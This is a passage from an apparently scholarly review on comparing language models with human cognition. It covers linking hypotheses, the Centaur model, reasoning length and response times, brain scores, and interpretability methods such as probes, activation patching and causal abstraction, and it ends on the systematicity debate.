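A single model that fits the data shows at most that such a fit is possible. In the fourth stage, researchers therefore compare models that differ in design, size or training, or disable part of a model, to find out which feature the fit depends on. For example, *Human-like learning in reasoning models* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues) compares agents that learn only from reward, agents that plan with a model of the game, and a large reasoning model. It tests them all against the same people's gameplay and brain recordings.

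### Linking hypotheses

Shah and colleagues discuss four ways of linking a quantity in a model to a quantity in people, and point out that a model can fit people well under one of these links and badly under another.

The most direct way to compare a model with people is prompting, in which the researcher gives the model the same instructions as the participants and compares their answers. The researcher can also repeat the prompt and compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread across people. However, small changes in wording can change the answers a lot, and some models tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. A smaller model may also answer incorrectly when asked whether a sentence is grammatical, even if it reliably gives grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones.

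Researchers can measure surprisal without asking the model questions. The surprisal of a word is −log₂ P(word | preceding text), so a word with a probability of 1/2 under the model has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. In the digit puzzle, a lower surprisal for "8 3" than for the other options would suggest that the model has picked up the pattern. The usual hypothesis is that people take longer to read words with higher surprisal. Surprisal has predicted reading times in many studies, but larger models, which predict text better, do not always predict reading times better. Values computed from a middle layer sometimes fit human data better than those from the last layer, and the hypothesis does not specify which layer to use.

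A third link compares distances between activation vectors with human judgments or response times. People are quicker to decide which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are far apart, such as 2 and 9, than when they are close, such as 8 and 9. If a model's vectors for 8 and 9 lie closer together than its vectors for 2 and 9, the distances can predict this effect. But the researcher has to choose a layer, a measure of distance and a way of combining the vectors of several tokens, and each choice can change the result.

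The newest way to compare models with people uses the text that some models write before they answer. The hypothesis is that people take longer to respond to questions for which a model writes more. However, this text may misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

All four links require the researcher to make choices, and someone who tries enough combinations will probably find one that fits. Shah and colleagues recommend testing several links on the same data and putting more trust in a result that holds under all of them.

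### Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built it from Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta makes available for download. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including every choice each participant made. The collection, Psych-101, contains about 10.7 million choices by some 60,000 people. The researchers then added new weights to Llama, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, and trained only these to predict the tokens that recorded people's choices.

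To test Centaur, the researchers held back a tenth of the participants and measured how much probability it gave to these people's choices. They averaged −ln P(choice), so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent for the choice a person actually made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

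Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. One task appears in Psych-101 as a story about spaceships, and Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a version about magic carpets. It scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61. In another test, people chose among three options, which no training experiment of this kind had offered. Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98. The gap is large partly because the specialised model did only slightly better than guessing evenly among the three options, which would score 1.10.

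In these tests, Centaur was given a person's earlier choices before it predicted the next one. Binz and colleagues also ran it through three experiments in which it was given its own earlier choices instead. One of these experiments separates people who plan ahead from people who repeat whichever choice was last rewarded. Centaur's runs included both kinds of behaviour and mixtures of the two, as people's do.

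Critics looked for conditions in which a good model of people ought to fail. People who hear a list of digits can usually repeat about seven of them. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could repeat 256 without a mistake. *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a spectacular failure. A theory of human memory has to explain why people forget, and a model with no such limit does not help explain this.

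Other critics removed the information a person would need to do the task. Centaur still predicted people's choices far better than the baseline cognitive models did, although its predictions should have become much worse if they depended on understanding the task. When testers replaced the instructions with an order to give one particular answer, Centaur often kept giving the answers that fitted the original experiment. According to Neuroscience News, the critics concluded that the biggest barrier to a general model of cognition is the model's failure to respond to what the instructions mean, rather than the amount of data.

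These tests suggest that some of Centaur's accuracy comes from habits in people's choices, though they do not show that its predictions are wrong. Someone who has chosen the left-hand option five times in a row will probably choose it again, and a model can predict this from the earlier choices without representing the task at all. The simulations partly address this concern, because in them Centaur had no human choices to continue and still behaved much as people do. But they cover only three experiments, and at least two of those were of a kind that Centaur had trained on.

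*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes an objection that would apply even if Centaur passed all these tests. It describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur proposes no mechanism and the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. If the method would have worked equally well on creatures with quite different minds, its success on human data is no evidence about how human minds work. Bowers and colleagues consider Psych-101 a valuable resource, but they make the same complaint in the title of their critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*.

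Binz and colleagues agree that Centaur is not yet a theory, and describe translating it into one as the next step. They illustrate this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. They first used DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to generate an explanation of the participants' choices, which was that people pick the product with more positive ratings, and in a tie go with the most reliable expert. Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They therefore replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average. The revised model fitted the choices as well as Centaur did, and its account of how people choose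 is explicit. This answers part of the objection, since researchers can use a purely predictive model to find what their theory has missed, though the evidence for the theory still consists of the participants' choices.

### The length of reasoning and the time people take

Developers train reasoning models by rewarding a language model for correct answers to problems. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer and tend to write more on hard problems. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues asked whether the length of this text predicts how long people take to solve the same problems.

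Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 and human volunteers the same problems, of seven types. They counted the model's tokens instead of timing it because its speed depends mostly on the hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, while puzzles about how one coloured grid turns into another took the most of both. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the correlation between human time and token count as 0.57 on average among problems of the same type, and 0.97 between the averages for the different types. The 0.57 is better evidence because it compares problems of the same kind. The 0.97 rests on only seven points, and some types of problem may simply have longer texts, which take people longer to read and could lead a model to write more.

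Three critical comments followed in the same journal, *PNAS*. Dujmović objected that two systems can have correlated profiles without sharing a mechanism, as a bird and a car might. Yueqing Hu, later the first author of *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, argued that the written steps may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next words but does not faithfully represent the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the text does not have to be faithful, any more than people's reports of their own thinking do. That reply is good within limits, because the link concerns only how much the model writes, and the amount could track difficulty even if the content were misleading.

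Vankov and colleagues argued that if a model solves a problem by writing tokens, changing the number of tokens should change its answers. They made another reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, write more, less or nothing before answering. In five of the six tasks, its accuracy hardly changed. It also wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, although people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and that it reproduces this pattern. *Performative Thinking?* likewise describes the correlation between solution length and problem difficulty as brittle, after an experiment with models trained from scratch on step-by-step solutions.

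De Varda and colleagues answered that the length of the text is related to accuracy and reflects the main things that make a problem complex. Hu and Wang tested the second claim by comparing arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as whether the sum required carrying or had three numbers instead of two. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind. This total exaggerates the evidence, because the 48 are 16 comparisons repeated at three settings of the models' "reasoning effort", and these settings barely changed how much the models wrote on arithmetic. The results for carrying are more telling. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was in digits, but not when it was in words. Similarly, the larger of the two models wrote reliably more for carrying when the problem was in digits, and the models together showed no reliable effect when it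 was in words.

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) bears on Vankov and colleagues' explanation because it compares DeepSeek-R1 with six models that learned to reason by imitating its written solutions. The average correlation with human response times was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for the imitators, which did worse than ordinary versions of the same models without this training. If long solutions to hard problems were enough to create the correlation, the imitators should have had a similar one. Instead, they wrote more on every problem, by a roughly fixed factor. Something about learning from reward seems to matter, though nobody has shown what.

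De Varda and colleagues now make the fairly modest claim that reasoning models and people both put more effort into problems that demand more. They do not claim that the two take the same steps. Vankov and colleagues add that even a perfect match between models and people would not show that thinking is possible without symbols, because researchers still dispute whether the models have learned symbolic processes of their own.

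### How to compute a brain score

A brain score measures how well a model's activations predict recordings from people's brains. In a typical study, people read sentences in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen (an indirect sign of neural activity) in many thousands of small cubes of brain called voxels. The researcher runs the same sentences through the model and records the activation vector *x* at one layer for each sentence. For each voxel, the researcher then uses regression to find weights *w* that bring the weighted sum *w · x* as close as possible to the recorded responses.

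The researcher fits the weights on most of the sentences and tests them on the rest, because a vector with thousands of numbers can fit a few hundred recordings almost perfectly by chance. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses to the held-out sentences, averaged over voxels. Researchers often divide it by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation any model could reach given that a person's response to the same sentence varies between readings. If the correlation is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.4, the adjusted score is 0.75.

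In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best transformers predicted nearly all the variation that the noise ceiling allowed in one set of brain recordings of people reading sentences. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Communications* that tracked people's brain activity as they listened to a story. Deeper layers of a language model matched later brain responses, as one would expect if both build up meaning in stages.

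A regression, however, uses whatever in the activations helps predict the recordings, which may have little to do with grammar or meaning. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) lists several controls that point to simpler explanations. (James Fodor is not the Jerry Fodor of the systematicity argument.) Some studies found that transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing about language, already score well. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, and its activations can carry information about sentence length. Other researchers shuffled the words in each sentence, which destroys its structure, and the scores fell only modestly. In another study, a fixed vector for each word, together with the rate at which the words arrived, explained most of what transformers could explain.

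High scores can mislead in research on vision too. Vankov and colleagues cite work on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks image-recognition networks by how similar they are to the brain's mechanisms for recognising objects. When researchers altered the images, they found the predictions depended largely on the backgrounds rather than the objects.

Some scores remain above zero after these controls. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activations predicted brain recordings better than those of a random network of the same design, so training must have contributed something. But on sentence reading, Centaur's correlation was only 0.007 higher than plain Llama's. Before attributing a high score to how a model represents sentence structure, a researcher needs to know how much of the score remains after accounting for word meanings, sentence length and timing.

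### Who did what to whom

James Fodor and colleagues wrote six sets of 18 related sentences (108 in all) for which word meanings alone would give the wrong prediction. One starting sentence was "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director." Swapping the roles gives "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment", which has the same words but describes a different event. Other versions kept the roles and added detail, such as "begrudgingly" or "up from the basement", so that fewer words matched but the event stayed much the same.

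Fodor and colleagues recruited 39 people and analysed the recordings of 30, after excluding seven who did poorly on comprehension questions and two who moved too much. Most participants read each sentence four times in a powerful (7 tesla) scanner. The researchers used representational similarity analysis rather than regression. For each pair of sentences, they measured how similar the brain patterns were and how similar a model's representations were, then compared the two measures across all pairs. If the measures correlate, sentences that produce similar brain patterns also tend to have similar representations in the model.

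They compared four main kinds of model. The first averaged the vectors of a sentence's words and so ignored their order. For the second, they averaged the scores of five transformers. The third, a hybrid, sorted the words by role, such as agent or location, and compared two sentences role by role. The fourth represented each sentence as a graph of relations between its parts. Before analysing the data, they publicly registered a prediction that the hybrid would do best and the word average worst, with the transformers in between.

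Over all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with the brain data, and the word average did about as well as the transformers. Most of these pairs have few words in common, so a model can separate them without any sensitivity to structure. Over the 918 pairs from the same set, the correlations in the brain's language regions were quite different:

| Model | Correlation with brain patterns |
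|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 |
| Transformers | −0.045 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 |
| Hybrid sorted by role | 0.070 |

The numbers are negative because a model that relies on the individual words rates the two sentences about the cameraman and the director as very similar, while the brain patterns for such pairs are relatively dissimilar. The transformers do better than the word average but are still not sensitive enough to the swap. Fodor and colleagues conclude that transformers do not represent sentence meaning in the same way as the brain.

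The result is good evidence that the brain patterns reflect who did what to whom. The conclusion about transformers needs more care, because even the best correlation is small. About 500 other people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the brain patterns over the 918 pairs. Fodor and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the two tasks differed too much, since the raters saw the sentences side by side and the people in the scanner read them one at a time. But if people's judgments of meaning do not match the brain patterns, a model's failure to match those patterns is weaker evidence that it gets the meaning wrong.

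Here too, the result depends on how the models are linked to the human data. The transformers' representations correlated with the human ratings at 0.66, nearly as well as the hybrid's at 0.68. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs directly, the correlation rose to 0.84, the best of any method. They had also used GPT-4 to assign the roles for the hybrid model. Transformers can therefore clearly work out who did what to whom, as Fodor and colleagues emphasise. Their comparison of representations used a single summary vector for each sentence, with all its numbers counting towards the similarity. Such a vector could contain information about roles that has little effect on the total.

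Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, found something similar without brain recordings. In four language models, the similarity between the overall representations of two sentences did not reflect whether the same person was acting in both. The researchers found only limited evidence of this information in any part of the activations they examined, but some attention heads tracked it robustly, whatever the syntax. The models extract the roles, but the roles influence their overall representation of a sentence less than they apparently do in people.

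### Which comparisons can decide between theories

A comparison can decide between two theories only if they predict different results. Two theories about the brain do so for the sentences about the cameraman and the director. If the patterns in language regions reflect only which words a sentence contains, swapping the roles should hardly change them, but if they also reflect the roles, the swap should change them a good deal. When Fodor and colleagues used all the pairs, the same recordings could not separate these theories. An ordinary brain score computed on a varied collection of sentences has the same weakness.

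Nearly all theories of reasoning predict that harder problems take longer, so the correlation between the number of tokens models write and people's response times does not decide between them. The difference between carrying in digits and carrying in words could help decide between two theories of mental arithmetic, but only if the theories predicted different results. The experiment with imitators does test two explanations against each other, but both are about why models write more on hard problems, not about people.

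Centaur's overall accuracy shows only that its behaviour resembles people's, since no theory of the mind predicts that a retrained Llama would do badly. The experiment with the expert ratings did test theories of how people choose. The competing rules predicted different responses for particular choices, and the participants' choices favoured one rule over the others. The researchers used Centaur to identify which choices to examine.

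## How mechanisms are found inside a model, and how sure the findings are

Researchers can record and change every activation in a language model, but not the activity of every neuron in a brain. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists having such access to brains, and note that many philosophers and scientists have argued it would still leave them far from explaining thought. Researchers who study language models have this kind of access, but are still far from explaining how a model produces its behaviour. They call the attempt to do so mechanistic interpretability.

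Methods for finding mechanisms inside a model differ in how much they can establish. Probes show that an activation contains some information, and interventions show that the model uses it. Causal abstraction tests whether the model uses that information as a particular algorithm would.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property out of a model's activations. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and she wants to know whether it stores *a + b* along the way. She runs it on thousands of problems, records the activation vector *h* at one layer, and trains a probe to predict *a + b* from *h*. The simplest probe is a weighted sum, *w · h*. If the probe predicts *a + b* well on problems it was not trained on, the layer contains information about *a + b*.

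The network may still not use this information. Millière and Buckner compare a probe to someone who throws block letters into a pond and works out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry information about the word, but the pond does not represent it. In the addition example, a layer might hold *a* and *b* side by side. A probe that gives each a weight of one would then recover *a + b* perfectly, even though the network never added them. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

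More powerful probes make this problem worse, because they can do more of the computation themselves or memorise the answers. Researchers have tried to correct for this, for example by controlling for how much a probe can memorise, but have never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

### Interventions

When researchers change an activation and watch the output, they are looking for a cause in the philosopher James Woodward's sense. He defines X as a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed.

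As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, the residual stream is a sum of contributions from all the earlier components. This makes such experiments easier, because researchers can replace one contribution and leave the others alone.

A common experiment, called activation patching, copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a good model continues with "Juana". In a second run, Juana does the giving and the model answers "Kristi". The researcher copies one activation from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from "Juana" to "Kristi", that activation carried information that helps decide between the names. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) places the method in a line of work that includes a 2020 study of gender bias in transformers.

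Researchers can identify a circuit, the part of the network that produces a particular behaviour, by repeating the swap for many components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that researchers need circuits because describing individual activations leaves out how components affect one another across layers.

Interventions can mislead too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) discusses a dispute over "dormant pathways", routes to the output that the model does not normally use but that a swap might activate. Defenders of one swapping method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That may be enough for an engineer, but a psychologist comparing the model's usual steps with those of a person needs to know that the swap did not make the model take different ones.

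Even a clean swap doesn't establish what the activation represents. In the mango example, it might represent the name "Kristi", the fact that the right answer is the second name mentioned, or the pattern in which the names occur. To choose between these possibilities, researchers need to state what each one predicts.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network responds to interventions as a proposed algorithm would. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network first computes *S = a + b*, stores *S* at some location *L*, and then adds *c*.

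The researcher first runs the algorithm on the inputs (1, 2, 3), for which *S* is 3 and the answer is 6. For (4, 5, 6), *S* is 9. If she replaces the 3 with this 9 in the first problem, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. She then runs the network on both inputs and copies the activation at *L* from the second run into the first. If *L* stores *S* and the network uses it as the algorithm does, the network's answer should change from 6 to 12.

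If the answer is 12, however, *L* might also store *b + c*, since 1 + 5 + 6 is 12 as well, or *a + c*, since 4 + 6 + 2 is 12 too. All three possibilities give the same forecast because each number in the second problem is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the first. A swap from (4, 6, 9) would separate them:

| What *L* stores | Answer after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after a swap from (4, 6, 9) |
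|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| *a* | 9 | 9 |
| *a + b* | 12 | 13 |
| *a + c* | 12 | 15 |
| *b + c* | 12 | 16 |
| *a + b + c* | 15 | 19 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. At 100 per cent, the algorithm describes the network exactly, at least for the swaps tested. Below that, it is an approximation. Researchers also have to compare the score with chance, because about half the predictions may come true by luck if a task has only two possible answers.

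In practice, a network rarely stores *S* in units of its own. Suppose a layer has two units, *u* and *v*, and the network stores *S* as *u + v* and *c* as *u − v*. For (1, 2, 3) the units hold 3 and 0, and for (4, 5, 6) they hold 7.5 and 1.5. Copying either unit alone would change both *S* and *c*. To change only *S*, the researcher has to copy the total, 9, and keep the difference at 3, by setting the units to 6 and 3. The network then answers 9 + 3 = 12. A method called distributed alignment search looks for such combinations automatically. It learns a rotation of the activation space that makes the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible, and researchers then test the result on new swaps.

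Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition test on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, after training it until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Up to layer 4, the model represented the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it represented only the total. Between those layers, the hypothesis that it had added the first two numbers did better than the hypotheses that it had added either of the other pairs, but it was only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, so no single order of addition describes it well.

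The hypothesis that the model stores the complete total was perfectly accurate at every layer, but Pîslar and colleagues call it trivial. If a swap carries over everything in the second run that affects the answer, the model will give the second run's answer whether or not it has added anything yet. So a perfect score is informative only if the proposed algorithm has intermediate steps that could have failed the test.

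The method also works on language. Geiger and colleagues trained a transformer called BERT and an older type of network to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". On new sentences, BERT got 88 per cent right and the older network got 46 per cent. Swaps showed that BERT had partly learned the tree-like algorithm used to label the sentences, but found no sign of it in the older network. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) later applied causal abstraction to Alpaca, a much larger language model.

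### Several algorithms can fit the same network

If researchers want to use a model to choose between theories of human reasoning, it matters whether only one algorithm can pass their tests. Méloux and colleagues checked this on networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for each of the two acceptable combinations separately.

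They first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone, and found 85. These circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations, each assigning every unit a logical step consistent with its activations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found perfect matches for both, 159 in all.

Larger networks had more possible explanations, with the median number of interpreted circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. Often no single explanation was the simplest by a clear margin, so preferring the simplest did not reliably identify one.

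These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the results may not carry over. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

If two algorithms fit a model equally well and correspond to rival theories of human reasoning, the model gives no reason to prefer either theory. Several explanations may still all be useful, much as physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions, but this helps less with the question of how people think.

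### A flexible enough mapping fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear mappings, such as rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without some such limit, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that solves the task. Their main assumptions, which are fairly weak, are that every layer retains enough information to tell the inputs apart and that its activations can be set to produce any possible output. An unlimited mapping can then identify the inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and set the activations to produce that answer, so the mapping does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

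Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They tested Pythia language models on sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. With a flexible non-linear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear mappings came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

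This is a reason to prefer linear mappings, but a network might store something non-linearly, and a linear search would then miss it. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a vector's direction to record which symbol occurred and its length to record where in the sequence it occurred. Sutter and colleagues use the term "non-linear representation dilemma" for the choice between allowing only linear mappings, which may miss the real algorithm, and allowing any mapping, which lets researchers find whatever algorithm they look for. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a variable non-linearly, so searching only for linear mappings may miss little in practice.

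They also reply more generally that although a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that can be mapped onto it, not every such algorithm explains what the network does. A good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. Two diamonds match two smiling faces, because the objects in each pair are identical, but the diamonds do not match a smiling face next to a frowning one. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. If a child uses it, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she fails, she has probably learned something narrower.

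Sutter and colleagues have evidence that this test also works on networks. The flexible mapping failed on new sentences containing names that had not been used to fit it. But in other experiments, flexible mappings did well on held-out examples even when the network was untrained. The test is therefore useful only if the new examples differ in kind from those used to fit the mapping, as arrows differ from faces.

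### Simple features hide complex ones

Before researchers can intervene on a representation, they have to find it, and the usual methods find some kinds more easily than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to report two features of a string of ones and zeros. The network could compute the easy feature from a weighted sum of the inputs, but the hard one depended on how the inputs were combined. The network learned both perfectly and used them in the same way, but the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variation in the activations just before the output, and the hard one for about 5 per cent.

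One cause is that networks tend to learn easy features first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first. Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads the feature over more dimensions.

As a result, networks can look similar without doing similar things. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks. These comparisons used representational similarity analysis, which researchers also use to compare language models with brains. A model may therefore match brain recordings well mostly because of simple features, or match them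 poorly even though it shares a computation with the brain. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this could help explain why quite different image-recognition networks match brain recordings about equally well. It might also explain, though nobody has tested this, why the overall vector for a sentence reflects little of who did what to whom even though some attention heads track it.

Interventions don't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually choose what to intervene on with the same biased methods. A strong intervention on one representation can also hide the effect of another. A successful swap shows that a mechanism matters, but there may be others that the researchers didn't look for. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible, so that researchers can see what the known mechanisms don't explain.

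### From one model to others

Most mechanistic findings come from one model or a few. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks when such a finding also holds for other training runs, model sizes and model families. The answer depends partly on what counts as the same mechanism. The second attention head in layer 3 may do different jobs in two models, even if they have the same design and training data. Trott suggests comparing what the components do, where they are, when they emerge during training, how they interact with other components, and what shape they have in the space of weights or activations. He regards a shared function as the minimum requirement.

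His test case is a simple mechanism, an attention head that mainly attends to the token just before the current one. He examined four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. For each size, he used nine versions trained on the same data from different random starting weights. At 16 points during training, he ran ten English stories through each version and measured how much each head attended to the previous token.

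Such heads appeared at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. A single curve accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly each model's best head attended to the preceding token. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply. Their locations varied much more. In the smallest model, for instance, the heads formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

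Trott presents this as a deliberately easy case. The models came from one family and saw the same text, so the result is weak evidence about other families. He also measured where the heads attended but did not intervene to find out what they contribute to the model's predictions. Still, the result suggests that researchers should be more cautious about generalising a mechanism's location than its emergence. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a procedure for estimating whether two models share an interpretation before anyone has worked out what it is.

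### What a finding needs before it bears on people

Even if researchers find that a model stores *a + b* in a particular set of directions in layer 7, and the finding survives all these doubts, they can't look for layer 7 in a person. But the claim that the model adds the first two numbers before the third is abstract enough to test on people, because it involves only quantities and the order of steps. Researchers have described several other mechanisms in language models at this level of abstraction, including symbolic structures that approximate a model's activations, "binding IDs" that link objects to their properties, and "lookbacks" that retrieve what a character believes.

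The finding also needs to lead to a prediction about people that a rival theory does not make. One theory might be that people add from left to right, and another that they look for an easy pair first. Both predict that people will answer 57 to "47 + 8 + 2". But people who add from left to right should be slower on that problem, where they first have to work out 47 + 8 and carry, than on "8 + 2 + 47", where the first step gives 10. People who look for an easy pair should start with 8 + 2 in both problems and take about the same time.

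Pîslar and colleagues think GPT-2 tends to add the first two numbers first because it cannot attend to later tokens. When it processes the second number, it has access to the first but not the third. If this constraint explains the order, people should add from left to right more often when they hear a sum one number at a time than when they read it and can see all three numbers at once. The model's mechanism gives researchers a reason to test this, though they could do so without a language model.

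## Compositionality: whether networks combine symbols

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether a neural network can build complex thoughts out of simpler parts. For a long time they could argue only from how networks work in principle and which tasks networks failed. Researchers can now look for the parts inside a trained network. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues found that, in several kinds of network, including language models, a network's activations can be replaced with values computed by an equation that combines symbols, with little effect on the network's answers. This result bears on the best-known argument against neural networks as theories of the mind.

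### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compared native speakers with someone who has memorised an enormous phrase book. That person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this, which arise because one can learn any entry in a phrase book without the others.

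Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought has no such gaps either, and not only in people. They were prepared to bet that animals which can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can generally also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
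2. The only available explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. The representations in a connectionist network do not have parts of this kind.
4. Therefore the mind, at the level at which it represents the world, is not a connectionist network.

To support the claim about networks, Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a simple way for a network to record who does what. It could have one feature, "John-agent", that is active when John acts, and another, "John-patient", that is active when someone acts on him. Such a network can distinguish the two sentences. But nothing in its design connects "John-agent" to "John-patient" any more closely than to "has-a-handle", so it could easily have one without the other. If human minds worked this way, it would be a mystery why people who can think one of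 these thoughts can always think the other. In a classical system, their term for one that operates on structured symbols, both thoughts contain the same symbol for John, so a system that can have one thought can also have the other.

They chose not to rely on the more famous claim that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, because connectionists could dismiss it as an idealisation. Rumelhart and McClelland had done so, pointing out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity is harder to dismiss because it concerns short, ordinary sentences.

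Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could run a classical system. The circuits of a VAX, a computer of the time, are also a network of switch-like elements that pass signals to one another, yet the machine processes symbols one step at a time. If the brain is like this, a connectionist network may explain how neurons carry out symbolic processes, but the psychological theory does not change. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. Either they cannot explain systematicity and so have no adequate theory of how the mind works, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought and so have no alternative to the symbolic theory.

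Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, describe two common replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn, that specialised networks can be more systematic than they claimed and that people can be less so. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* reports that adults who have just learned something new may give the systematic answer only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. This is a good reason to doubt that people apply new rules flawlessly, but it barely weakens the original examples, because nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John".

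### A vector that records who chases whom

Paul Smolensky denied that a network's representations must lack parts. His paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* had already described the tensor product representation, a way to store a structure in a pattern of activation. It treats a structure as a set of fillers, each in a role. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the subject role and "dogs" the object role.

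Suppose the fillers and roles have these vectors:

cats = (1, 0), dogs = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0), object = (0, 1)

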